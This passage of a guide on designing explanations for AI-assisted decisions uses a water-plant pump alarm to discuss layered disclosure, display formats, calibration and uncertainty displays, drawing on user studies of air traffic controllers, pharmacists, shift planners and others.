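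The difference came back in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. The difference disappeared again when a message on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual. These results are consistent with the extra information overloading people and keeping them from noticing the bathrooms, but the overload is only inferred from the prices they gave. The evidence also comes mainly from one made-up apartment and from people who don't value property for a living.

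The warning message is the most useful part for a designer. A few words about what is unusual in this case helped more than a full account of how the model treats every case. If vibration at the water plant jumped from normal to 7.4 within a second, the operator should see that before any breakdown of the system's estimate.

More recent results also suggest that detail can make wrong advice harder to correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when its advice was broken into finer parts. Adding a written explanation did not measurably reduce these corrections, and it raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% interval: 0% to 33%). Because the amount of detail and the presence of an explanation can have different effects, designers should test them separately.

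### Layered disclosure

Layered disclosure, which software designers usually call progressive disclosure, keeps the detail available without making everyone read it. The screen shows a short explanation by default, and the operator presses a button for more. The idea goes back to the Xerox Star, an office computer from 1981. *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) proposes it for intelligent systems because people also tend to explain themselves only when the situation calls for it. For example, a system that predicts risk could show its score with one short sentence, and further presses could bring up a summary of the model or of how its developers collected the data.

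Software can produce the layers by removing one kind of information at a time. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to a system that uses formal logic to detect events such as illegal fishing. The system's full reasoning includes steps that no reader needs, such as the inference that a person on a yacht is wherever the yacht is. The researchers wrote three rules for simplifying it, and each rule they applied produced a shorter explanation.

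In a test with 123 members of the public and five industry experts, participants generally preferred the more complex explanations, but only after the software had removed the low-level logic. They cared most about whether the causes fitted together. The experts did not need the background knowledge, and its value to other participants varied with the person and the scenario.

At the water plant, the designer can use the costs to choose what goes in the first layer. If the vibration sensor is loose and the true vibration is normal, the chance of a fault falls from 70% to 2.5%, well below the 9.1% that justifies a shutdown. A sign of a loose sensor can therefore change the decision and belongs in the first layer, while the system's feature attribution can go in a later layer.

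| Layer | When it appears | Text on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | With every alarm | Shut down: 70% chance of a fault. Vibration and temperature are both high. Vibration jumped within a second, so check the sensor. |
| Details | After one press | Vibration 7.4 (limit 7.0). Temperature 92°C (limit 80). With both high, 280 of 400 past alarms were faults. If either were normal, the advice would be to carry on. Maintenance history not included. |
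| Background | After another press, or after the shift | Results of all 1,000 past alarms. Assumed costs: missed fault 10, needless shutdown 1. How each reading affects the estimate. |

*ReTrace* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for the long written reasoning that some language models produce before answering. It shows the main phases first, then offers summaries, then the raw steps. After early feedback, its developers limited how many items a reader could open at once, which is sensible on any crowded screen. Displays for vehicles and ships often use transparency levels, which divide information by type (the system's plan, the reasons for it and the predicted outcome) and don't necessarily hide any of it.

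The best direct test of layering supports it less than its popularity would suggest. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested descriptions of the data behind an AI system with 32 people. The descriptions were either summaries or detailed versions, and appeared either all at once or in steps that the reader opened on demand. Participants preferred the detailed versions, which raised their trust and sense of understanding but also their cognitive load. Revealing the text in steps did not effectively reduce that load, but it made people feel that they had learned more.

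On the project page *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, Anik recommends presenting detailed text in steps and claims that this kept load about as low as the summaries did. The published abstract contradicts that claim and deserves more weight. But with only 32 people, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in load.

The load from the detailed versions was also moderate, averaging 3.5 out of 7 in Anik and Bunt's *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, so there was limited room to reduce it. Anik and Bunt add that participants read some parts of the detailed text and overlooked others, so they may have felt that they understood the system better than they did. Nobody in the study had to make a consequential decision, so the study can't show whether detail or layering would help an operator choose correctly.

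Opening a further layer can also raise confidence without improving the decision. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy to 49.8%, still far below the AI's accuracy of about 76%. Seeing the explanation did not measurably improve accuracy (p = 0.96), although people's confidence rose.

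### When operators never open the second layer

A layer of detail doesn't help operators who never open it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most participants who were given links to sources never clicked one. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) reports similar behaviour with a tool for judging whether an algorithm is fair. Some participants explored all of it, while others moved quickly through the tutorial without using the hover and click features.

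Suppose 50 of the plant's 1,000 alarms come from a loose sensor, and the only warning about it is in the details layer. If operators open that layer for one alarm in five, without knowing which alarms need it, they will see about ten of the 50 warnings. If the warning is in the headline, they will see all 50. Reading them takes two and a half minutes, at three seconds each.

Layering still saves a lot of time. Suppose the headline takes four seconds to read and the details take 20. Reading both for every alarm would take six hours and 40 minutes per 1,000 alarms. Opening the details for only one alarm in five would cut this to about two hours and 13 minutes. Because operators would then skip the details for most alarms, the headline needs to include everything that could change the decision, while most other details can wait.

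Designers can count how often operators open each layer, but those counts are hard to interpret. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* found that such counts did not predict how well participants understood the tool or how much load they reported. An operator might open a detail out of curiosity or confusion, and the log would look the same. Participants wanted the explanations to remain available throughout, so a "don't show this again" option should leave a way to get them back.

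### Adapting detail to the person

Explanations may need to be adapted because people know different things. A trainee may need to read that high vibration and heat often go together in a failing pump, but reading this would waste an experienced operator's time. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, whose qualifications and language backgrounds varied widely. They argue that AI systems should adapt explanations to the user, which language models now make easier. They illustrate the idea with mock-up screens. Their study provides evidence about what staff need, but not about whether adapted explanations improve decisions.

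Some researchers have also proposed adapting explanations to a person's need for cognition, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. People who enjoy it might read long explanations that others would skip. Studies of music recommendation, nutrition advice and tutoring systems found that people high and low in this trait responded differently to AI support.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no such difference in a harder task. Their 288 participants each decided whether to approve eight loan requests, some without AI, some with only a prediction, and some with one of four kinds of explanation. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or cognitive load. Both groups gave the applicant's details the most weight, followed by the explanation, then the AI's prediction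 and its stated confidence and accuracy.

Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less as tasks get more complex. Their study varied the kind of explanation, not its length, so it doesn't rule out that some people make better use of long explanations. But it gives designers a reason not to sort operators by personality questionnaire.

Operators could instead choose their own settings, but this also has drawbacks. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) gave 64 non-experts equivalent information about a model, using settings for generating counterfactuals that were fixed, varied at random, or chosen by the participants. Participants who chose their own settings reported the most mental demand and frustration, and understood the model no better. Those with fixed settings were the most likely to feel that they understood it.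 Choosing which inputs a counterfactual may change is harder than choosing between a short and a long text, so a simple button for more detail would probably burden operators less.

People's preferences are a poor guide to the right amount of detail, since an operator who asks for more may simply want reassurance. Blom and colleagues review several experiments in which people rated more complex explanations more highly, including one in which they preferred extra details that had nothing to do with the cause. Longer explanations also tend to make people more confident in an answer, whether or not it is right. In a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, cited by Lage and colleagues, very detailed explanations raised trust but led to overreliance, while short or absent ones prevented overreliance but lowered trust.

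Personalized explanations also cause practical problems in a control room. Two operators discussing an alarm need to know that they have read the same warning, and software that labels someone an expert may hide a fact that person doesn't know. One compromise is to show everyone the same headline and vary only whether the details are open by default. At the water plant, the details layer could start open for trainees and closed for experienced operators, and the software could open it for everyone when a reading looks unusual.

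## Choose between text, charts, highlighting and interactive displays

The same facts about a pump can appear as a sentence, a table, a chart, a coloured patch on a picture or a chatbot's answer. The form determines how much work the operator has to do to use them. Suppose vibration has reached 7.4 and the operator suspects a loose sensor. The text "vibration 7.4 (limit 7.0)" doesn't help, because the number is the same whether vibration crept up over ten minutes or jumped within a second. A line chart of the last 15 minutes shows which happened. But an operator who needs the number for the maintenance log would have to estimate it from the chart.

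### Cognitive fit theory

In 1991 the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory to explain why experiments comparing graphs with tables gave conflicting results. According to the theory, a person solving a problem builds a mental picture of it from both the display and the task. If the two emphasise the same kind of information, the person can use the display directly, with "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). Otherwise, the person has to convert one kind of information into the other, which takes time and introduces errors.

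Christiaens, Wets and Vanthienen (1998), in *Developing a Decision Support System Using the Cognitive Fit Approach*, explain the two kinds of task in the original theory. Tables suit symbolic tasks, such as reading or comparing exact values, while graphs suit spatial tasks, such as seeing a trend or comparing two patterns. The table below applies this distinction to the pump alarm. Its last two rows cover formats other than graphs and tables, so they are based on later work and on analogy.

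| What the operator has to do | Form that fits | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Read an exact value | Number or table | Vibration 7.4, limit 7.0 |
| Compare two options | Short table | Average cost: shut down 0.30, carry on 7.00 |
| Judge a trend | Line chart | Vibration over the last 15 minutes |
| Follow a chain of reasons | Numbered steps, or boxes joined by arrows | Both readings high, so 70% chance of a fault, so shutting down costs less |
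| Find something in space | Map, or a mark on a picture | The pump's position on a plan of the plant |

A mismatch between format and task can slow operators down and also cause them to miss information they need. Christiaens and colleagues cite research showing that decision-makers tend to use only the information displayed, in the form shown, and often ignore anything they would have to convert. An operator who needs a trend but gets a column of numbers may never work out the trend.

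Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested cognitive fit theory with 128 business students. The students saw a year of bank deposits and withdrawals in a graph or a table, then answered questions about exact values (symbolic questions) or trends (spatial questions). Matching the display to the task markedly improved performance on the symbolic questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing exact values in tables than for showing trends in graphs.

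The theory also seems to hold for maps. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making* (1998), people with a map were faster and more accurate than people with a table when the task depended on which areas bordered each other. When borders didn't matter, people with the map were still faster, but less accurate. A map of the water plant would help an operator see which pumps share a pipe, but might encourage a hasty answer about which pump has the highest vibration.

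Real decisions are harder to classify. Christiaens and colleagues sorted about 15 types of quality-control decision at a chemical plant. Accepting a delivery called for a table, to compare its test results with the standard. Correcting a product's formula as its quality started to slip called for a graph, to spot the trend. But the more complex decisions combined several tasks, and people under time pressure sometimes switched to a display that fitted the task badly. Complex symbolic tasks were also the exception to the findings of *Advancing our understanding and assessment of cognitive effort* (2022), which measured effort with eye tracking. Cognitive fit is a good way to choose a first design, but it isn't enough to determine which design will work best for a complicated decision.

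### The same attribution as highlights, a bar chart or text

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of presenting feature attribution. Its 283 participants each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits, family background and debts. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. One group got no explanation. The others saw the importance of each item as red and green highlighting on the table, a bar chart or a written description.

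Participants often barely looked at the explanations, and half of the final choices took less than 5.9 seconds. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to pick the answer that was clearly wrong, and 87% of those who received that explanation missed the instruction. But the AI had agreed with the first choice of everyone in that group, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, participants took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with them.

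Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on the harder cases. Compared with no explanation, highlighting nearly doubled the time participants spent on the final choice, the bar chart roughly tripled it and the text quadrupled it, though much of the increase was reading time.

The bar chart and the text were also more persuasive. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the text multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5, and the bar chart by 4.9. Spillner and colleagues describe participants as "6.5x as likely to switch", but 6.5 is an odds ratio, so this wording overstates the effect. If someone would otherwise switch 36% of the time, multiplying the odds by 6.5 raises that to 79%, a little over twice the original rate. The estimates are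 very imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 21.7 for the text. Highlighting had no clear effect on switching.

The researchers tested highlighting and no explanation in one round, with suggestions they had written in advance. They tested the bar chart and text in a later round, with a real model and SHAP values, so some of the difference between the rounds could come from the system or the participants rather than the explanation format. The comparison between the bar chart and the text is more reliable, and it gives little reason to think that one persuades people more than the other.

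Participants often switched to the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Those with no AI experience who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Participants with AI experience were more selective with the text, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With the bar chart, however, this experienced group switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Spillner and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences statistically. Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what the AI would have scored alone.

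Other researchers have also found that text has a stronger effect than visuals. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that written explanations improved people's performance significantly while visual ones did not. A review, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites a finding that text persuades people more than visual explanations do.

### Interactive displays for checking a chain of reasons

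Long written reasoning is hard to check because the reader has to remember earlier results while reading later steps. For example, to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long, a solution has to calculate both lengths in inches, convert them to feet and multiply. If it wrongly converts 60 inches to 6 feet, every later step can still look sensible.

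In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed results from 125 US undergraduates, who each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw the solutions in one of four forms: plain step-by-step text, interactive text that appeared one step at a time, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram with numbers in boxes and arrows for the operations. The students said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

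| Form | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive forms beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the interactive forms could be due to chance, as could the difference in time between each of them and plain text.

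The first column of results is weaker evidence than it appears, because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average for any form, so a display that only made people more suspicious would have raised these scores. The figures for finding the wrong step are better evidence, because suspicion alone doesn't reveal where the error is. But the study can't show whether interactive displays would also lead people to reject sound reasoning, which matters a great deal for a system that is usually right.

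It is also unclear which feature helped. The interactive versions put the problem next to the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. Plain text had none of these, although a designer could add them without buttons or arrows. *Graphionale* (2026) describes a fairer way to compare text with diagrams, in which both forms contain the same argument and the text has headings and bullet points.

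At the water plant, a diagram could connect the two readings to the chance of a fault, then connect that chance and the two costs to the recommendation. If a spare pump were now running, a missed fault would cost far less, and an operator who knew this could point to the box that was out of date. Few operators would need the diagram at every alarm, so it belongs in a lower layer of the display.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

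Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested a visual explanation in a Toulouse simulator with eleven experts, who had an average of 15 years' operational experience, and ten students near the end of their training. Software searched for ways to keep aircraft apart and proposed the best one it found. The plain display showed the proposed routes, the instructions to give each pilot and the smallest distance between the aircraft.

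The heat map also showed the alternative routes that the software had tried. An area was green where those routes kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red where the aircraft came closer. A controller who wanted to turn an aircraft left instead of right could see whether that would cause a conflict, and so could answer a contrastive question without reading any text.

All 21 participants used both the heat map and the plain display while wearing a headset that recorded their brain activity. The researchers estimated workload by dividing the strength of theta waves at the front of the head by the strength of alpha waves towards the back. This ratio tends to rise with mental effort, and it was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). Participants also said they were more willing to use the system with the heat map (p = 0.048), but they didn't expect it to improve their work more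 than the plain display would (p = 0.62).

In interviews, though, the experts favoured the plain display. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen, hide important information and distract them from other aircraft. Participants saw more use for it in training and planning. The findings from the brain recordings and the interviews may be compatible, because a picture can make one conflict easier to think about while making the rest of the screen harder to monitor. The analysis covered only one scenario per display, so it can't confirm this. The study also has no results on whether controllers made better decisions, and it compared the heat map with AI-only support, not with the same information in another form.

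A controller can misread a heat map without noticing. Where green and red overlapped, a route was safe only if another aircraft changed course enough, a condition that is easy to overlook in a patch of colour. The software also filtered out less relevant routes, so an area without colour was not necessarily unsafe.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

A chatbot lets an operator ask for a fact instead of looking for it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts, filters and tables, both using the same invented factory data. Neither tool explained a recommendation, so the study is about finding and combining evidence, which operators also have to do when they question a recommendation.

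Each manager did three tasks of increasing complexity. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The scores are percentages of the maximum possible.

| Task | Score with chatbot | Score with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

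The chatbot was clearly faster on the easiest task. It also scored higher on that task, but this result is less certain because the main analysis supports it, while according to the discussion no single task showed a reliable difference. On the other two tasks, the differences in both time and score could be due to chance.

Cognitive fit theory alone would not have predicted the result on the easiest task, since comparing values across days should suit a dashboard. The likely reason is that the chatbot did the comparison for the manager. On the harder tasks, managers had to combine several facts, which stay visible on a dashboard but scroll out of view in a conversation. Another part of the explanation is that 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted in some of the task's wording, and these users finished about 59 seconds sooner on average.

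Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may also have narrowed the gap. The two harder tasks had no single right answer, and their scores measure agreement with the researchers' solutions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A newer one might score better, but it would still have to present its evidence so that people can compare several facts at once.

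Figliè and colleagues suggest a chatbot that answers a question and then opens the relevant chart. They did not test it, but it would suit the water plant. An operator could ask "has this pump done this before?" and get a one-line answer next to a chart of the pump's earlier alarms.

### What each form leaves out

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) recommends numbers for developers and others who check systems, and text for people without technical training. Job titles are only a rough guide, because the same operator may need a short sentence during an alarm and the full figures afterwards. The last column of this table is therefore partly a judgement about both the person and the situation.

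| Form | What it leaves out | How people misread it | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | How large a difference is | They take fluent wording for strong evidence | Newcomers and occasional users |
| Table of numbers | The shape of a change over time | They treat every row as equally important | People who know the normal values |
| Chart | Exact values | They compare bar heights without checking the axis | People who watch the same readings every day |
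| Highlighting or heat map | Why the coloured part matters | They take the colour for the location of the fault | Experts who can inspect the coloured part themselves |
| Reasoning diagram | How certain each step is | They take an arrow for proof | Trainees and reviewers with time to check |
| Chatbot | Anything the operator didn't ask about | They take a short answer for a complete one | People with one specific question |

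Small choices within a form can matter as much as the form itself. If the vertical axis of a bar chart starts at 6.8 instead of zero, a vibration of 7.4 looks three times as high as the limit of 7.0, when it is actually 6% higher. A line chart can hide differences if it covers too long a period. Over two weeks, a ten-minute rise and a one-second jump both look like a vertical line, so operators can't see the sign of a loose sensor. Red and green highlighting is a poor choice for the roughly one man in 12 with a colour-vision deficiency, unless the display also uses symbols or labels. Displays of uncertainty can cause similar trouble, as the shift planners' problems with the shaded band showed.

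Combining formats solves some of these problems. A small line chart of the last 15 minutes could go next to the pump alarm's headline and readings, because each part does something the others can't. A bar chart that repeated the text would only give the operator more to look at.

### Why people may prefer a form that doesn't help them

The students in Vessey and Galletta's study preferred tables to graphs. Many also understood that different tasks suit different displays, so their opinions had some value. The researchers still concluded that giving managers the displays they want would have little effect on their performance, and that designers should study the task instead.

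People feel the effort of using a display immediately but may never find out about the mistakes it caused. In Figliè and colleagues' study, managers reported a lower workload with the chatbot than with the dashboard on all three tasks, but the difference on the hardest task was less than half that on the easiest. On the hardest task, the chatbot made them neither faster nor more accurate. They were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could check its output with another tool, which suggests that they didn't assume it was reliable just because it was easier to use.

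Familiarity also affects preferences. The plain display resembled tools the air traffic controllers already used, which may have made it more attractive to the experts. Their complaint about clutter may still be valid, because they know what else has to fit on the screen. A designer who dismissed it as resistance to change could miss a hazard.

Sometimes people like the form that helps them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, participants who used the diagram had the highest accuracy and the highest satisfaction. But each participant used only one form, so nobody chose the diagram over the others. Those who used the interactive text were the most eager to study maths that way again, even though their accuracy was the lowest among the three interactive forms.

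If the plant's operators say they prefer the message "vibration is high" to a line chart, the designer should test whether they still notice a loose sensor without the chart.

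## Show how uncertain the recommendation is

When the plant's system estimates a 70% chance of a fault, about three in ten of the pumps it recommends shutting down will be sound, even if the software works as intended. Displaying the 70% makes this clear to the operator, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is reliable, which depends partly on how many similar alarms the system has learned from.

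### Chance in the world and gaps in the data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Of the 400 past alarms with high vibration and high temperature, 280 (70%) came from faulty pumps and 120 from sound ones. Another thousand such alarms would make the 70% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which pumps were faulty. Only a new kind of information, such as an inspection result, could do that.

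Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the plant installs a new type of pump, the system may still display 70% after seeing only a few alarms from it. That figure could be far off, and more records would improve it.

With aleatoric uncertainty, the operator should weigh the stated chance of a fault against the costs. A 70% chance is well above the 9.1% that justifies a shutdown. With epistemic uncertainty, the operator should treat the number as a weak guide and look for other evidence if that evidence could change the decision. If seven of ten similar alarms were faults, the plausible range for the true rate is 35% to 93%, and a shutdown is the better choice throughout that range. If one in ten was a fault, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The better action depends on where in that range the rate lies, so an inspection is worth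 considering.

Clinicians seem to want different displays for the two kinds. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians about an AI system that prescribes drugs and hands a case to a clinician when its confidence is low. They asked what the screen should show in those cases, and the table gives the two most relevant answers.

| What the screen should show | Several drugs are defensible | Similar patients are rare in the training data |
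|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs, with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues argue for withholding the recommendation when similar patients are rare, because the model then has no tested basis for one. The clinicians surveyed were split, and some wanted both displays. Most worked in one university hospital system, and the survey measured their preferences, not what would improve their decisions.

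### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain about 80% of the time. Suppose an early version of the plant's software displayed the following confidence levels for its recommendations.

| Readings | Past alarms | Stated confidence | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
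| Vibration and temperature both high | 400 | 90% | 70% |
| Only vibration high | 180 | 95% | 94.4% |
| Only temperature high | 320 | 97% | 97.5% |
| Neither high | 100 | 98% | 98% |

A common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between the last two columns, weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |accuracy − confidence|

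Here it is about 8.3 percentage points, and nearly all of that comes from the first row. An operator who saw only the average would not know that the problem is in the shutdown recommendations.

Engineers can often correct a model's confidence scores without retraining it. They compare the scores with the results on cases they had set aside, then replace each score with the accuracy they observed for cases with similar scores. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used this kind of method on a rain-forecasting model. Its calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8, while its accuracy barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

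A designer should check that scores are calibrated and also that right recommendations get higher scores than wrong ones. The plant's system is right for 860 of 1,000 alarms, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it showed a score of 86% every time. But that score would never help an operator decide which recommendation to doubt.

Correcting a score may not change the decision either. At the plant, a 70% chance of a fault and a 90% chance both justify a shutdown. If a needless shutdown cost 40 units instead of 1, the operator should shut down at 90% but keep the plant running at 70%, so the error in the first row would be expensive.

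Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration affects what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. People's choices followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust didn't differ measurably.

According to prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choices, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the formula and setting that Nizri and colleagues used, people would treat a stated 90% as about 79%. The researchers therefore also tried exaggerating the calibrated probabilities before displaying them, and people's choices then followed the predictions more closely.

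This practice is doubtful in a control room. Operators who follow a prediction more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, and an operator who kept records would discover that the displayed numbers were wrong.

### Five ways to display uncertainty

| Form | At the water plant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% chance of a fault | Looks the same whether it comes from ten cases or 400 |
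| Frequency | 280 of 400 alarms like this were faults | Depends on what counts as "like this" |
| Prediction interval | Vibration in one hour: 6.8 to 9.2 | Readers may look at the ends and ignore the width |
| Verbal label | Fault likely | People attach different probabilities to the same word |
| Warning of an unfamiliar case | Only three past alarms from this type of pump | Operators may ignore it if it appears often |

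A frequency can show both kinds of uncertainty. "7 of 10" and "280 of 400" both mean 70%, but the second is clearly based on more cases. Rewriting "7 of 10" as "70 of 100" for tidiness would mislead the operator by overstating the number of cases.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared frequencies with percentages. Their 50 participants, none trained in diagnosing skin cancer, judged whether 15 skin photographs showed cancer. For each photograph, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI was right in 12 cases. One group saw no confidence information, and the others saw the model's raw score, a calibrated score or a frequency.

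With the frequency format, participants who had disagreed with the AI were more likely to switch to its answer when the model's confidence was higher (p < 0.001). The other three groups showed no such link. Frequencies also seemed to limit false confidence. When participants and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, participants' confidence fell by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 with frequencies but rose by 13.3 points without any confidence information.

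However, none of the formats reduced overreliance. Participants who started with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 12 of 21 cases when they saw frequencies and in 8 of 18 cases when they saw no confidence information. The difference among the four groups could easily be chance (p = 0.72), since each group had only about a dozen people.

The frequency format in this study was also more complicated than "7 of 10 cases like this". For a confidence of 72%, participants read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would be benign. At 94%, the 51 would become about 88. A 22-point difference in confidence therefore appeared as a difference of about 37 images, which may be why participants responded to it. The result is encouraging for frequencies, but the study didn't directly test the simpler wording.

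Verbal labels are quick to read, and people respond to them strongly, as Steyvers and colleagues found with "I am sure" and "I am not sure". A designer should fix the meaning of each label, for example by using "likely" only for chances between 60% and 85%, then check the labels against results, as with percentages.

### Prediction intervals for shift planners

A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value 95 times in 100. Rollwagen and colleagues tested such intervals with hospital staff, using a prototype that showed a model's forecasts of a ward's care needs and unplanned absences for the next 30 days. After a session with an experienced shift planner, they grouped the hourly forecasts into early, late and night shifts. The researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested whether people could read the intervals, not whether the intervals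 contained the actual values as often as they should.

The 16 participants thought aloud as they used three versions of the forecast: a plain line, a line with a shaded interval, and a third version that also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. For each version, they answered questions about the late shifts on 11 days and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The scores for the two questions below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect.

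| Version | Days with the most absences | Days with the most uncertain absence forecast | Confidence in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.75 | Not asked | 5.00 |
| Line and interval | 0.72 | 0.31 | 3.94 |
| Line, interval and past forecasts | 0.68 | 0.50 | 4.44 |

Adding the interval clearly lowered confidence (p = 0.006). When past forecasts were added as well, confidence didn't differ significantly from either other version. Participants found more of the most uncertain days when they had the past forecasts, but they always used that version last, so practice may explain the improvement. On the matching question about the least uncertain care forecasts, their score fell from 0.38 to 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance.

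Lower confidence can be a good result, since a planner should be less sure of an uncertain forecast. But these participants often misread the interval, so some of their doubt probably came from confusion. Rollwagen and colleagues note that people in earlier studies understood prediction intervals without instructions and became more confident with them. The drawing, the task and the audience may all affect how people respond to an interval.

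Some planners who broadly understood the interval still couldn't use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain. A message such as "Absences hard to predict on 16 March: consider one spare nurse" would show every planner how to act on the uncertainty. Rollwagen and colleagues also recommend suggesting actions, giving worked examples, and replacing the shaded band with colour-coded categories or written warnings, though they haven't tested these.

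In the second half of the study, participants accepted or declined six suggested shift changes with explanations and six without. Most of their comments about the explanations were positive (32 of 49, with four negative). But the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions participants accepted (p = 0.73) or their confidence, which averaged 5.75 with explanations and 5.69 without (p = 0.89).

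The only statistically significant changes were that participants looked less at the shift plan (p = 0.020) and more at the suggestions (p = 0.037). The study took place at one hospital and used partly invented data, and its 16 participants were too few to rule out a modest effect on acceptance.

### A histogram for pharmacists

A larger set of decisions comes from *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), in which 30 US pharmacists checked whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched the prescribed drug. Each pharmacist made 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI found a match on four features, such as colour and shape. The other half also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities from the same model.

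To produce those probabilities, the software ran the model 50 times on each photograph, switching off random parts of the model each time. The model is confident if the results cluster at a high probability and uncertain if they spread out. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| Situation | No AI | AI without histogram | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
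| Wrong drug, AI approves it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a wrong drug. That conclusion is weak, because each pharmacist saw only two such cases with AI. With 15 pharmacists in each group, the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions out of 30.

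The clearer result is that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious about bottles the AI had approved. They rejected more correctly filled bottles, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower than with AI alone (93.1% against 94.2%). If 100 of every 10,000 bottles held the wrong drug and the AI was always right, the rates in the table imply that the histogram would help pharmacists catch about four more of those 100, but they would also reject about 500 more correctly filled bottles. That could be worthwhile if a mistake might kill a patient, but it would add a lot of work.

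Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster, although they looked longer at the filled bottle, for a median of 0.92 seconds against 0.80 (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*). They were about seven years younger on average, which might account for some of their speed.

### When a confidence score is enough

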